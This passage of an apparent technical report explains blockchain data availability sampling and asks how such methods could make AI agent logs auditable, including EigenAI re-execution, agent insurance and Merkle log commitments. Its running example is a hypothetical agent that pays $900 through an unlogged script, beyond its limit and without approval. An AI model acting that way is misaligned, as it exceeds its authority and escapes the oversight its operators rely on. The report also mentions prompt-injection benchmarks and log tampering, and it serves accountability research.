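The calculation assumes that the extra pieces really do lie on the polynomial, and a dishonest producer might fill them with something else. Suppose it withholds the second number from the small example and publishes 3, 7 and 12 for the other positions:

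```
position      0    1    2    3
height        3    ?    7   12

line through positions 0 and 2    gives 5 at position 1
line through positions 0 and 3    gives 6 at position 1
line through positions 2 and 3    gives 2 at position 1
```

Three-quarters of the pieces are available, so most samples succeed, but nobody can recover the missing number. A full node can prove the fault by publishing the three points, since they don't lie on one line. For a block of 4,096 pieces, the same proof would need 4,097 points, which is more data than the original block and too much for light clients to handle.

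Al-Bassam and colleagues solve this by arranging the 4,096 pieces in a grid of 64 rows and 64 columns. The producer extends every row to 128 pieces, and then every column, making a 128 by 128 grid of 16,384 pieces. Each row and column has its own Merkle root, and the header commits to all the roots. If the producer encodes something wrongly, at least one row or column will be inconsistent, and a full node can prove the error by sending only enough pieces to rebuild that row or column. For a 1-megabyte block, the proof takes about 27 kilobytes, and a light client can check it in a fifth of a millisecond.

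The square has a price. The producer has to publish four times the original data instead of twice, and it can hide something by withholding about a quarter of the pieces instead of half. To hide one piece, it must withhold at least 65 of the 128 pieces in that row, because any 64 would restore the row. But each of those 65 pieces also belongs to a column, and the column would restore it unless at least 65 pieces were missing there as well. So the producer has to withhold at least 65 × 65 pieces. For a grid that starts with k rows and k columns:

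```
share that must be missing     (k + 1)^2 / (2k)^2
    for k = 64                 4,225 / 16,384  =  25.8%
    for very large k           1/4

client detects the gap         about 1 - (3/4)^s
    for s = 15                 1 - 0.013  =  98.7%
```

Al-Bassam and colleagues give a detection probability of more than 99% for 15 samples. This is correct for their smaller grid (k = 32), where the producer has to withhold 26.6% of the pieces, but the probability falls towards 98.7% for larger grids. A sample from a 1-megabyte block takes 368 bytes, including its Merkle proof, so 15 samples take about 5.5 kilobytes.

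The three methods compare as follows:

| Samples per client | No coding, one of 4,096 pieces missing | One-dimensional code, half missing | Two-dimensional code, a quarter missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.07% | 87.5% | 57.8% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 99.997% | 98.7% |
| 30 | 0.7% | More than 99.9999% | 99.98% |

KZG commitments, a newer kind of commitment, make fraud proofs for the encoding unnecessary. A KZG commitment fixes a polynomial of limited degree, and the producer can prove that a given piece lies on it. A wrongly calculated piece has no valid proof, so clients reject it as soon as they receive it. According to the Polkadot Blockchain Academy, Ethereum's design uses KZG commitments, while the blockchain Celestia uses fraud proofs. Al-Bassam and colleagues had already noted that if producers could prove their encoding correct with a short proof, it might be best to return to a one-dimensional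 encoding, since smaller fraud proofs were the only significant advantage of using two dimensions.

In all these schemes, the producer fixes the set of coded pieces in advance and clients choose among them. *From Indexing to Coding* (Grundei, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2025) proposes committing to the uncoded data instead and generating coded pieces when clients ask for them.

### What sampling depends on

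A client that receives all 15 of its samples knows only that those 15 pieces exist, because a producer could answer those requests and withhold everything else. Sampling works only if many clients take samples and pass them on to full nodes, so that the producer can't answer all their requests without releasing enough data to rebuild the block.

Clients must together collect 12,160 different pieces of the 16,384-piece grid to be certain of rebuilding the block, whichever ones the producer withholds. Many clients will request the same pieces by chance. Al-Bassam and colleagues calculate that 1,129 clients with 20 samples each, or 451 clients with 50 each, would have a 99% chance of collecting enough. A coarser grid with k = 16 needs only 69 clients with 20 samples each, but each piece of a 1-megabyte block would be 16 times as large. Buterin puts the requirement at a few hundred clients in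 practice. He considers this trustworthy but weaker than running a full node, which can check availability without relying on anyone else.

Even with enough clients, the producer can deceive the earliest ones. Suppose the first 200 clients request 20 pieces each. Together they receive at most 4,000 pieces, fewer than the 4,096 in the original data, so nobody can rebuild the block. If the producer then stops answering, all 200 have accepted a block that isn't available, and only later clients find out. To prevent this, clients could send each request separately through a network that hides the sender and shuffles the order. The producer could then no longer favour the first clients, and its refusals would be spread randomly across all clients. Al-Bassam and colleagues analyse this arrangement but assume the anonymising network works perfectly.

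The design also requires every light client to be connected to at least one honest full node that is online and willing to send fraud proofs. An attacker who controls all of a client's connections can keep those proofs from reaching it. Full nodes might also take bribes to keep quiet. Breidenbach and Juels (2026), in *Resilient Alerting Protocols for Blockchains*, argue that in existing systems the total cost of such bribes often grows only in proportion to the number of people who could raise an alert. Doubling the number of watchers would then only double the cost, which may be small compared with the value of the fraud. But the attacker has to bribe every watcher, and doesn't necessarily know who they are.

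Messages have to arrive on time too. Al-Bassam and colleagues assume a maximum network delay, and their light clients wait twice that long for a proof of wrong encoding before accepting a block. If the network is slower than assumed, a client may accept a bad block before the proof arrives. Users can protect themselves by waiting longer, but this makes payments slower.

If all these assumptions hold, light clients will very probably reject blocks with invalid transactions or missing data, even when most producers are dishonest. Like full nodes, they still need an honest majority to protect them against double spending, where producers replace part of the chain with another version to undo a valid payment.

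### Committees that vouch for the data

A simpler approach is to appoint a committee. Each member downloads all the data, keeps a copy and signs a statement that it is available. Under the usual rule, described in *State of the art of Data Availability*, the network treats the data as available once enough members have signed.

Choosing how many signatures to require is hard. In a committee of ten with a threshold of nine, nine members would have to collude to certify data that nobody else can get, since a single honest signer would have a copy and could publish it. But two members who refuse to sign, or whose computers fail, can block certification. With a threshold of five, the committee keeps working until six members drop out, but five dishonest members can certify data that they withhold from everyone else.

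Outsiders can check the signatures but can't tell whether the signers downloaded the data. Feist (2021) points out that a member who signs without downloading still gets the full reward. In his example, an honest member makes a profit of $1.00 per signature and a lazy one $1.10. Lazy members cause no harm as long as the producers are honest, so they may not be noticed until an attack.

Some systems require members to put up a deposit, which they can lose if they withhold data. Ethereum's documentation page *Data availability* describes this as much more secure than a committee without deposits. However, the penalty's effectiveness depends on the evidence of withholding, and a member who publishes the data late creates the same uncertainty as a producer who does. EigenCloud's *EigenDA Whitepaper* describes a service that combines the two approaches by using an erasure code for the data and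 giving more weight to signatures from operators with more money at stake.

Choosing a committee's members at random makes it harder for an attacker to control. In one of Buterin's examples, 10,000 validators (participants who put up deposits to help run the chain) are randomly divided into 100 committees of 100. An attacker with less than about 30% of the total stake has almost no chance of getting a majority in any committee. Random selection doesn't protect against an attacker who can hack or shut down computers once the committees are known, because they need to target only a small number of computers to break a single committee. The network could then penalise only the members who signed, so a successful attack might cost the attacker little.

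### Sampling on Ethereum

Ethereum adopted sampling mainly because of rollups. A rollup is a service that processes transactions away from the main chain and posts compressed batches of them to Ethereum. Optimistic rollups treat each batch as valid unless someone submits a fraud proof, typically within seven days. A challenger needs the batch's data to produce this proof. Since March 2024, rollups have been able to post the data in blobs, 128-kilobyte packets that are cheaper than ordinary space on the chain.

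Every full node downloaded every blob until the Fusaka upgrade on 3 December 2025, which introduced a sampling scheme called PeerDAS. Wagner and Zapico describe the scheme for cryptographers in *A Documentation of Ethereum’s PeerDAS*. The software extends each blob to twice its length with a one-dimensional code, cuts it into 128 cells and stacks the blobs as rows, so that cells in the same position form a column. Nodes can check each cell using KZG commitments and rebuild all the blobs from any 64 columns.

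At launch, an ordinary node had to download at least eight of the 128 columns. If only 63 columns were available, one too few to rebuild the data, the chance that eight randomly chosen columns would all be among them is:

```
63/128 × 62/127 × 61/126 × ... × 56/121  =  0.27%
```

A single node would therefore detect the problem 99.7% of the time. A node's columns depend on its network identity and stay the same from block to block, so a producer could work out a particular node's columns and supply only those. But the producer can't do this for thousands of nodes at once without releasing enough columns for someone to rebuild the data.

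PeerDAS reduces the work of the nodes that run the network, but light clients, such as wallets on phones, don't yet benefit from it. Although Al-Bassam and colleagues designed sampling for light clients in 2018, those on Ethereum still have neither sampling nor fraud proofs, according to Ethereum's documentation. They instead trust signatures from a committee of 512 randomly chosen validators, which changes about once a day. Neu notes in *Data Availability Sampling* (2022) that Celestia, by contrast, was built around sampling.

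Ethereum's next upgrade, Glamsterdam, has no confirmed date. In October, Chowdhary (2026) reported in *Ethereum Delays Glamsterdam Hoodi Test, Pausing 200M Gas Aim* that developers had postponed the upgrade's trial on Hoodi, one of Ethereum's test networks.

### Why availability is not storage

Ethereum nodes must keep blob data for 4,096 epochs of 6.4 minutes each, or about 18 days, after which they can delete it. Under an earlier plan that Feist described in 2021, validators would have stored their share of the data for around 90 days.

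The data stays available for eighteen days, which is long enough because challenges to a rollup's batch must be made within seven. Rollup operators can pay more to keep their data on the chain permanently by posting it as part of an ordinary transaction.

Ethereum's documentation distinguishes availability from retrievability, the ability to get old data back. The Ethereum protocol guarantees only that the data was available when nodes had to check it. Feist, the namesake of Ethereum's long-term sampling design, danksharding, told CoinDesk (2023) that "data publishing" would be a better name for data availability.

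After the 18 days, anyone who wants the data has to get it from someone who chose to keep it, such as the rollup's operator or a company that runs an archive. The commitment stays on the chain, so the recipient can check the copy against it.

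## Publishing agent records in the manner of a blockchain

A blockchain node rejects a block if it can't confirm that the block's data is available, even when there is no other sign of misconduct by the producer. People who deal with AI agents could follow the same rule and accept no result until someone other than its producer holds the data needed to check it. The producer has a reason to hand over the data while it is waiting for acceptance, but afterwards it may gain more by withholding it.

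### Records before payment

The supplier with the $900 order could apply this rule without a blockchain. Its terms of sale could require the buyer to deposit a record of the approval with a third party, such as an escrow firm, before the supplier ships an agent's order. The escrow firm would check that the record specifies the supplier, the amount and the person who approved the order. It would keep the record for two years and release it to either side in a dispute. If the buyer later disowned the order, the supplier could get the evidence from the escrow firm instead of the buyer.

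A customer that pays an operator for an agent's work could likewise withhold payment until the escrow firm confirms that it holds the log. If the operator's invoice lists 40 bookings, the firm would confirm that it has a log entry for each of them and, if the log is encrypted, the key. The operator then can't edit or delete those entries when the customer complains three months later. The operator could still have left a 41st booking out of the log, because the escrow firm receives only what the harness wrote.

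*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes such a contract for damage that agents cause, such as deleting too many rows from a customer's database. In the system, called Recourse, the operator commits in advance to what the agent may touch, how to repair damage, which evidence counts, how long it must be kept and how to calculate compensation. The operator also locks a deposit in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases money according to fixed rules. After an accident, the system tries to restore the data, then uses signed receipts to calculate the remaining loss. If a required receipt is missing at the deadline, the deposit stays frozen and the claim goes to a default rule or an arbitrator.

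Recourse ranks receipts by who can vouch for them. It pays automatically if anyone can recompute the receipt from public data, or if the database's provider has signed it. If only the operator's own software signed the receipt, an arbitrator decides. A customer could copy this ranking into an ordinary contract.

In tests with simulated database failures, Recourse cut uncompensated harm by about half compared with permission checks and local repair alone. A conventional escrow account with the same payout rule covered the same losses, so the blockchain is useful mainly to parties that can't agree on someone to hold the money.

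### EigenAI step by step

EigenAI, described by Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, applies the rule to the output of language models. It publishes an encrypted record of each answer so that others can run the same request again and compare the results:

1. The client signs a request that fixes the model's software package, the type of graphics processor, the driver version, the settings for choosing words and the random seed. The request can include a Merkle root of any documents or tool outputs that the prompt refers to.
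2. An operator, which has put up a deposit, runs the model.
3. The operator encrypts the request and the output, and signs a receipt containing a hash of each. It publishes the encrypted record and the receipt on EigenDA, a data availability service.
4. A challenge window opens. Anyone can ask a few verifiers for an informal check, which carries no penalty, or file a full challenge.
5. In a full challenge, the network draws a committee of verifiers, favouring those with larger deposits. Each verifier starts a protected environment on its own hardware. The decryption key is split among several holders, who send their shares once the hardware has proved which software it is running.
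6. Each verifier decrypts the record, runs the request again, compares the two outputs byte by byte and votes. The result stands if at least two-thirds of the votes confirm a match. Otherwise the operator loses its deposit and the committee's majority output replaces the original.

Records have to be published before the challenge window opens, because nobody can rerun a request they can't obtain. Eigen Labs' *EigenDA* points out that for most systems of this kind, an availability failure can become a safety failure. If an EigenAI operator could withhold the record until the window closed, a false answer would stand.

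### The evidence for identical outputs

The byte comparison is fair only if honest runs always match exactly. They often don't on ordinary graphics processors, which may add the same numbers in a different order each time and so round the sums differently. EigenAI fixes the order of the additions as well as the seed, software and hardware.

Alves and colleagues tested this on two machines with Nvidia H100 processors, using 1,000 prompts for summaries, reasoning and code. The outputs matched in all 10,000 runs. They also matched when the researchers varied the number of requests processed together by 20%, or gave the processors other work at the same time. Outputs from an A100, an older processor, never matched those from an H100, so verifiers need the same type of processor as the operator. During development, faulty memory caused some mismatches, which the team fixed by switching on error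 correction.

These results are strong, but even if every run counts as an independent test, 10,000 matches don't rule out a mismatch rate of up to about 0.03%. A rare mismatch matters more here than in most software because it could make an honest operator lose its deposit.

The modified software was only 1.8% slower than the standard version. That comparison used batches of eight requests, but EigenCloud's *EigenAI Overview* states that the service processes each request separately. Providers normally batch requests to save money, so the extra cost may be much higher than 1.8%. Alves and colleagues give no figures for the cost of a full challenge, in which every committee member must rerun the model.

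EigenCloud's *Deterministic Inference Is Here* announced that EigenAI was live. But in April 2026, EigenAI's documentation still described access as available on request and verification by independent operators as a goal. The company planned to publish its software so that users with their own H100 GPUs could check results. The service runs only open-source models, so it can't check an agent built on a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

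### What EigenAI's users have to trust

| Who or what | What happens if the trust is misplaced |
|---|---|
| Nodes that store the records | Nobody can rerun a disputed request |
| Verifiers | A false result stands, or an honest operator loses its deposit |
| Holders of the key shares | They read private requests, or prevent anyone from decrypting them |
| Protected hardware | Private requests leak, or a verifier's software is not what it appears to be |
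| Potential challengers | False results stand because nobody disputes them |
| The operator | It misuses the private requests it handles |

The split key protects privacy, but it gives its holders control over the evidence. Suppose ten people hold shares and any seven can rebuild the key. Seven who collude can read every record encrypted with it, and four who refuse to cooperate can block every challenge. EigenAI also replaces the key periodically, and the holders' software then rejects requests to use the old one. This protects old conversations if someone later breaks into the system, but a supplier who complains after the change can't have the record decrypted, even if a copy still exists.

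L2BEAT's *EigenDA*, an independent risk review, reported in March 2026 that storage nodes faced no financial penalty for misbehaving. Anyone who wanted to detect withheld data had to download all of it, and Eigen Labs itself ran the component that encodes the data and distributes it to the nodes. L2BEAT has since listed the storage period as 14 days, which is long enough for a short challenge window but not for most commercial disputes.

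A single honest verifier can detect a false output but can't overturn it alone. In a committee of 30, it takes 20 dishonest votes to uphold a false result, but only 11 to take an honest operator's deposit. The design assumes that honest verifiers hold at least two-thirds of the total deposits.

Encryption also makes it harder to know when to challenge an answer. Outsiders can check the operator's signature and the hashes, but they can't read the answer to judge whether it looks wrong. They can still challenge at random, but a well-founded challenge will usually have to come from the client. Alves and colleagues list the operator among those who never see unencrypted data, but this contradicts their own procedure, in which the operator has to run the model on the request.

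EigenAI's receipts don't yet cover an agent's calls to outside tools, though Alves and colleagues plan to add signed logs of those calls. Until then, a successful check can confirm only that the model generated the request for the $900 order.

### Insurance claims decided from the agent's log

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's actions instead of its model's output. The provider of an email assistant might promise, for example, that the assistant will write only to addresses on a list. The provider writes the promise as a rule that software can check, publishes a hash of the rule so that it can't change the rule later, and locks money in a smart contract. In the paper's example, each proven violation pays 0.1 ether, the currency of Ethereum, from a reserve of 1 ether. After ten payouts, further claimants wait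 until someone adds money.

While the agent works, software in the harness records each tool call. After each entry, it sends the user a signed hash of the log so far. Before each call runs, it also sends a signed hash of that call and waits for the user's software to store the hash. The provider keeps the log itself.

A user who suspects a violation files a claim and pays a small deposit. The provider then has three days to send the log to an independent verifier, which compares it with the hashes and applies the rule. If the log is late or doesn't match the hashes, the user receives the same payout as for a proven violation. Hua and colleagues note that a payout therefore doesn't prove that the agent broke its promise.

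This default rule removes most of the benefit of withholding a log. It also avoids the difficulty blockchain networks have in deciding who is to blame for missing data, because both sides accept one verifier's word on whether the log arrived in time. However, an honest provider also has to pay if it accidentally loses the log.

Hua and colleagues tested the procedure with 16 claims on Base, a network built on Ethereum. Two of the claims concerned a file that the agent had written outside its permitted folder. Both times, the provider had deleted the log entry before publishing any hash of the log on the blockchain. The user who filed a signed hash with the claim won because the remaining log no longer matched it, while the user who filed without one lost because the log looked clean. The signed hashes added less than 80 milliseconds per tool call, and publishing hashes on Base cost less than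 a cent per session.

### Violations that the logs did not show

The researchers then ran the rule checker on recorded runs from three benchmarks. It detected a violation in 63.6% of the 709 runs that contained one, and wrongly flagged 20 of 298 runs that didn't. Results varied greatly between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Runs with a violation | Detected from the original records | Detected after adding records |
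|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: attacks hidden in the agent's reading matter | 427 | 93% | Not tested |
| τ³-bench: customer service under a written policy | 274 | 18% | 60% |
| ClawsBench: office tasks | 8 | 3 runs | 3 runs |

The overall figure is high mainly because most of the violations came from AgentDojo. Its attacks have a specific aim, such as sending money to the attacker, and a list of permitted recipients catches most of them. Many τ³-bench rules depend on what the customer said. For example, an agent may have to get the customer's consent before changing a booking, and the only record of that consent is a sentence in the chat, which a simple rule can't interpret.

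Hua and colleagues found that many agents don't record permissions and other important facts as structured data (labelled fields that software can read reliably). They therefore gave the τ³-bench agents a tool that asked the customer to approve a specific call and recorded the answer. This and other additions raised detection across all three benchmarks to 79.8%, counting AgentDojo at its original rate. An approval recorded this way includes the details of the action, which Zhao's result on authorization also requires.

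Better forms won't prevent every error, because some violations can only be identified by interpreting the conversation. In 81 of the runs that the checker still missed, the violation depended on whether the agent had a basis for what it told the customer. False alarms arose in a similar way. One user asked an agent to email hotel details to their wife and gave her address in the message, but the checker flagged the email because the address was not on the list of permitted recipients. With a real policy, the user could have claimed a payout for an email they had asked for.

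Some of the benchmark labels are also uncertain, because three language models decided by majority vote which τ³-bench and ClawsBench runs contained violations. On τ³-bench, their labels matched those of human reviewers on 27 of 30 sampled runs. In the ClawsBench sample, human reviewers found five violations and the models flagged only one, so the ClawsBench results show little about detection.

The insurance also depends on the provider correctly installing the recording software on every route to a tool. When an agent uses a command line, the log records the command but not all of its effects. A provider could also trigger violations in its own sessions and pay itself the reserve before real users claim. Hua and colleagues expect this would ruin the provider's reputation, since anyone can see that the reserve is empty.

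### A hash without the log

Many proposals for putting agent records on a blockchain publish much less than EigenAI does. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes grouping an agent's log entries into batches of, for example, 100, building a Merkle tree over each batch and publishing only the tree's 32-byte root. The operator keeps everything else. A log of 100,000 entries took up about 51 megabytes in the paper's tests, and its 1,000 roots total 32 kilobytes. At the paper's assumed prices, publishing those roots would cost about $6,900 on Ethereum itself or $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it.

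With private checkpoints, an operator can give the auditor and the supplier different versions of its log without either noticing. Publishing the root on a public blockchain solves this problem, because if both check their version against the same root, at least one won't match. In the tests, comparison with the published roots exposed all ten forked logs, while a hash chain alone exposed none.

The supplier still can't read the log. To check the $900 order, the supplier needs the entry, the Merkle proof and, if the entry is encrypted, the key, all of which the operator holds. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that the blockchain guarantees only that the commitment exists. They recommend a separate agreement, such as the escrow deposit, on who stores the log and when they must disclose it.

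The Observation Commitment Protocol (OCP) is a method for recording the hash of any piece of data on a blockchain and checking the data against it later. Its documentation is unusually explicit about the method's limits. *Evidential Survivability* (Zwicker, 2026), written by the protocol's developer, states that OCP does not prove that an observation is true, that anyone authorised an action, or that an AI system's decision was correct. It also states that "OCP does not guarantee data availability." The original specification, *Observation Commitment Protocol (OCP) v1.0.0*, also excludes availability from its goals, and its checking procedure starts with the original data. The discussion of the proposed Ethereum standard, *ERC-8281*, adds that the record doesn't reliably identify who submitted the hash unless the reader has a separate reason to trust the program that recorded it.

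Zwicker argues that such commitments can still be checked after the company that made them has disappeared. This is true for anyone who has kept the data. If nobody has kept it, the hash doesn't even prove that there was a log, because anyone can publish 32 random bytes.

Another limit is that a published hash does not prove when a record was written. In a similar proposal, *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026), the hash shows only that the record existed by the time the blockchain included it. In the logs for tx-19, the approval is recorded as four seconds before the email's delivery at 10:02:15. If the firm published a hash of the approval at 10:03, an auditor could be sure only that the record existed by then. Someone could have written it at 10:02:40, after the email had gone, and entered the earlier time.

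## Where the comparison with blockchains fails

Suppose an operator publishes its agent's entire log, not just a hash, and takes every step a blockchain would take to make sure others can get it. The agent buys office supplies and may spend up to $500 per order. Its harness logs every call to the payment tool, and on Monday the agent uses it to pay for orders of $40, $60 and $25. The agent also runs a script that opens a supplier's website and pays $900 there, using a company card saved in the browser. Nobody approved this payment, and the harness doesn't log what scripts do on websites.

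That evening the operator extends the log with an erasure code, publishes a commitment to it and lets thousands of computers sample it. Every sample arrives, so anyone can rebuild the log. Its hash chain verifies, and no entry is above $500. The operator hasn't hidden anything and doesn't know about the $900 payment.

On a blockchain, the same checks would have led the network to reject an invalid payment. The checks work there because seven premises hold, only some of which Al-Bassam and colleagues state formally. The division into seven, the purchasing example and the judgements about what each repair leaves unresolved are this report's own analysis. Facts and proposals from other people's work appear under their names.

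Bindschaedler and colleagues come closest to making this comparison. They describe their recorder as built like a rollup, with local execution, batched commitments and public settlement, but say the recorder commits only to the integrity of the recorded events, while a rollup also commits to the correctness of the resulting state.

### The data is the thing being judged

A ledger's state is whatever results from applying the published transactions to the previous state:

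```
new state = transition(old state, transactions)
```

Only entries on a blockchain's ledger can change a balance. If a block producer leaves out a payment, that payment has not happened. The payer can complain of delay or censorship, but the ledger is still correct. Once nodes know that they can get all the data, no payment on that ledger can be hidden from them.

The company in the example lost $900 whether or not the harness logged the payment. Sampling and auditing therefore compare different things:

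```
sampling tests      published log = committed log
an auditor needs    committed log = what the agent did
```

Taking more samples can't show an auditor whether the log is complete. Erasure coding makes gaps easier to find only in data the operator has committed to, and an order that never entered the log leaves no gap in that data.

Blockchains have the same difficulty with outside facts, which engineers call the oracle problem. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019) gives the example of buying a physical item with cryptocurrency. The network can confirm the payment, but it needs a person or a sensor to report whether the seller shipped the item. According to *Investigating Assumptions and Proposals for Blockchain Integration in the Circular Economy* (2023), a blockchain's consensus verifies only the data needed to add a block, such as a transfer of bitcoin. People can store almost any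 other data there, including an agent's log, but the network checks it no more than an ordinary database would.

The best remedy for a missing log entry is a second record kept by someone the action has to reach. The card issuer's statement, for example, lists the $900 payment that the log omits. Zhao suggests that guidance should ask operators to name a second record-keeper for every class of consequential action in each deployment, and to reconcile the two records routinely. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose using protected hardware to run the software that passes on tool calls, so that outsiders would not have to trust the operator to leave the recording switched on. This would make the recorder harder to bypass, though not impossible.

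An auditor still has to know which other records to request and compare with the log. Statements from the company's main bank account match all three logged payments. The fourth payment is on the card's statement, which the auditor will request only after learning that the agent could use the card.

### Validity is a computation

Al-Bassam and colleagues assume a function that takes a list of transactions and the ledger's state, and returns true or false. Any two honest nodes with the same data get the same answer, and neither needs information about why anyone made a payment.

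For an agent, the most similar check is to run the model again, as EigenAI does. Suppose the operator had recorded the model's output when the model wrote the script that paid the $900. The verifiers would rerun the model, get exactly the same script and unanimously confirm the result. This would show that the operator's model wrote the script, which is all that Alves and colleagues mean by integrity, but the payment would still be unauthorised.

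A computer can check permission only if the permission is expressed as data. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does this for purchases with signed authorisations called mandates, one for the checkout and one for the payment (*Beyond the Mandate*, 2026). Both contain the same hash of the checkout, which ties the payment to a particular purchase. For purchases made while the user is absent, each final mandate also links back to a more general one. A credential provider issues a payment token only after verifying the payment mandate.

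But a valid mandate can be based on bad information. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) points out that AP2 checks the signatures but can't prevent errors or manipulation in the agent's earlier reasoning. For example, a dishonest product page might lead the agent to select an overpriced chair as the best match. If the user then signed for it, every signature would be valid.

A computable rule also doesn't determine whether a permitted action was sensible. An order for $450 of toner is within the $500 limit even if the toner fits none of the company's printers. Some rules can't be made computable at all because they depend on meaning, such as Zhao's example that an agent "discloses no identifying information". Records also can't show what a person understood when approving an action.

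### A block without its data can be refused

The network checks a block before the block has any effect, whereas an auditor normally checks a log after the agent has acted:

```
blockchain    publish data → check it → accept it → balances change
agent         act → write log → publish log → check it
```

Rollups depend heavily on this order. *Framework for AltDA Secure Integration on Ethereum* describes rollups that keep their data with a separate availability service and post only commitments to Ethereum. The rollup's nodes go through the commitments one by one, discarding any that are malformed or whose data the service has not stored. They also skip data they can't decode. After refusing an entry, they carry on as if nobody had posted it. Every possible input must have a defined outcome, because an undefined one could halt the rollup and freeze its users' money.

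The company can't act as if the $900 payment never happened. The card issuer might reverse the payment, but nobody can unsend an email or restore a deleted database without a backup. An agent's software therefore has to refuse an action before it happens, as the software does in the strict mode Shaw tested.

Waiting for each record to reach the disk is slow. Shaw cites a prototype by Beshane that handled 27,193 requests a second when it buffered its records, but only about 242 when it forced each one to disk. Tracekit, another system Shaw cites, reduces the delay by dividing tools into two classes. If it can't sign records, it blocks one class but lets the other run, and later adds a signed note about the gap. An operator could, for example, block payments and deletions but let web searches continue.

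None of this would have stopped the $900 payment, because the script did not send the control system a permission request. The supplier's website could have required a mandate before accepting the card, but only if it had identified the buyer as an agent. Even on the routes it covers, such a control can permit an action that turns out to be harmful. Nian and colleagues therefore maintain that blocking does not remove the need for auditing.

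### Anyone may read the data

Full nodes on a public blockchain can read the transactions without permission, and light clients that take samples depend on this openness for their fraud proofs.

A purchasing log contains negotiated prices, account details and the names of staff, so the operator will want to encrypt it before publishing. Sampling still works, because an erasure code can encode any data, but it can't distinguish an encrypted log from random bytes. On Ethereum, a dishonest rollup operator can also fill a batch with gibberish, but the rollup's software detects this and drops the batch. Nobody can check an encrypted log for gibberish without the key.

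Bindschaedler and colleagues offer a way to share parts of an encrypted log. Their software derives a key for each batch of entries from one master secret, then a separate key for each entry from its batch key. An auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand gets three keys and can't derive the others from them. The auditor can also use a Merkle proof to confirm that an entry belongs to the published log without reading it.

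This selectivity depends on cooperation. If a court orders the operator to hand over a batch key, the recipient can read every entry in that batch. The operator can also destroy the key, which makes the entries unreadable even though the encrypted data stays public. A firm could use this to delete personal data or to get rid of evidence. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't assume that destroying the key satisfies the GDPR.

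Encryption therefore moves the availability problem from the log to the keys. If only the operator holds the keys, it can refuse access as easily as if it had kept the log on its own server. It can instead split them among several holders, as EigenAI does, but then those holders decide who reads the log. The parties need to agree in advance who may request a key, how quickly the holders must answer and what happens if they don't. Depositing the keys with an escrow firm is simpler, but secrets can then leak from the firm as well.

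### Checking happens at once

Ethereum's nodes can delete rollup data after about 18 days because the time for challenges has passed. By then the network has settled the new balances, and later transactions can rely on them. No similar process settles an agent's conduct, and an auditor might not look at its orders until the following year.

Deletion can make fraud possible even on a rollup. The AltDA framework describes an attack in which a rollup's operator stores data with the availability service, waits until the service deletes it, and only then posts the commitment. The commitment is genuine and the service did store the data, but nobody can retrieve it any more. Rollups prevent this by rejecting commitments that are too old. That rule wouldn't stop an agent's operator, who can publish the log on time and wait, because most complaints will arrive after the data has been deleted.

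The repair is long-term storage, and for this purpose erasure coding carries over well. Suppose the operator divides the coded log among six archives, so that any three of them can restore it. The six shares together take up as much space as two full copies. If each archive has a 10% chance of losing its data within two years, and the losses are independent, the chance of losing the log is:

```
one full copy                     10%
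two full copies                   0.1 × 0.1  =  1%
six shares, any three enough      about 0.13%
```

Brömme also suggests a component that regularly checks the stored records against their published commitments and publishes a hash of its own reports. If one archive lost its share, the component could detect the loss while the other archives could still replace the share.

The calculation is too optimistic if the archives use the same cloud provider, because one failure could affect several of them. Someone also has to pay for the storage and preserve the keys for as long as the data is kept. Data protection law may limit how long the operator can keep some entries. Even a perfect copy of Monday's log won't show next year's auditor the $900 payment, because the original log doesn't contain it.

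### Many independent readers

Sampling on a blockchain typically needs hundreds of clients, and it works best if the producer can't tell which requests come from the same client. In an AI audit, by contrast, the company knows who the auditor is, has agreed to the visit and usually runs the server that answers the requests.

If a single auditor asks for random pieces of a committed log and receives all of them, this is good evidence that the operator has the log, because it could not otherwise have answered, but not that anyone else can get it. That would be a serious failure on a blockchain, but it may not matter to the auditor, because an ordinary log is small enough to download in full. Sampling saves bandwidth, but auditors more often lack permission to see the log or time to read it.

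The people an agent deals with could provide the independent check that is missing. Suppose that each evening, every supplier expects a Merkle proof that its order is in the published log. On Monday, three suppliers receive one. The fourth has a receipt for $900 but no proof, so it knows the log is incomplete without seeing anyone else's order.

Certificate Transparency, a similar system already used on the web, keeps public logs of the certificates that identify websites. Shaw explains that each log's operator signs a promise to include a certificate within a set time, and that auditors can later check whether the operator kept it.

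Checks by suppliers lack the main benefit of erasure coding, however, because hiding one order doesn't force the operator to hide others. If one supplier in ten checks, a log that omits a single order has a 10% chance of being exposed. If it omits 20 orders from different suppliers, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Suppliers also have little reason to check once they have been paid. And when an agent deletes a file or reads a confidential document, there may be no outside party with a record to compare with the log.

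### Checking is cheap and mechanical

A single honest node can prove to a whole blockchain network that a payment is invalid, because every light client can check its fraud proof in milliseconds. An honest auditor who finds something suspicious in a transcript has no such proof, so other people have to trust the auditor's interpretation or read the transcript themselves, and they may disagree.

Rerunning a model is mechanical but takes a lot of computation. *AZR* (2026) notes that users can't rerun a model with billions of parameters just to check its answer. If every Ethereum node had to rerun even a fairly small model, the work would exceed the network's limit on computation per block many times over.

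Reading the transcript is harder still. Even if the operator had published Monday's full transcript, including the command that started the script, that command might contain only a file name. The auditor would then have to open the file and recognise that it makes a payment.

Dai and colleagues measured how well three AI models read the records of coding agents. The models identified the software fault that the agent had been asked to fix 91%, 74% and 81% of the time, but they were much worse at judging the evidence. For each answer, they had to quote passages from the record and label whether anything other than the agent's own words supported each passage. The share of passages they labelled as supported was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the share that had such support.

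The models also had trouble telling whether someone had altered a record:

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |

Giving the models the log kept outside the harness as well hardly changed how often they identified the fault.

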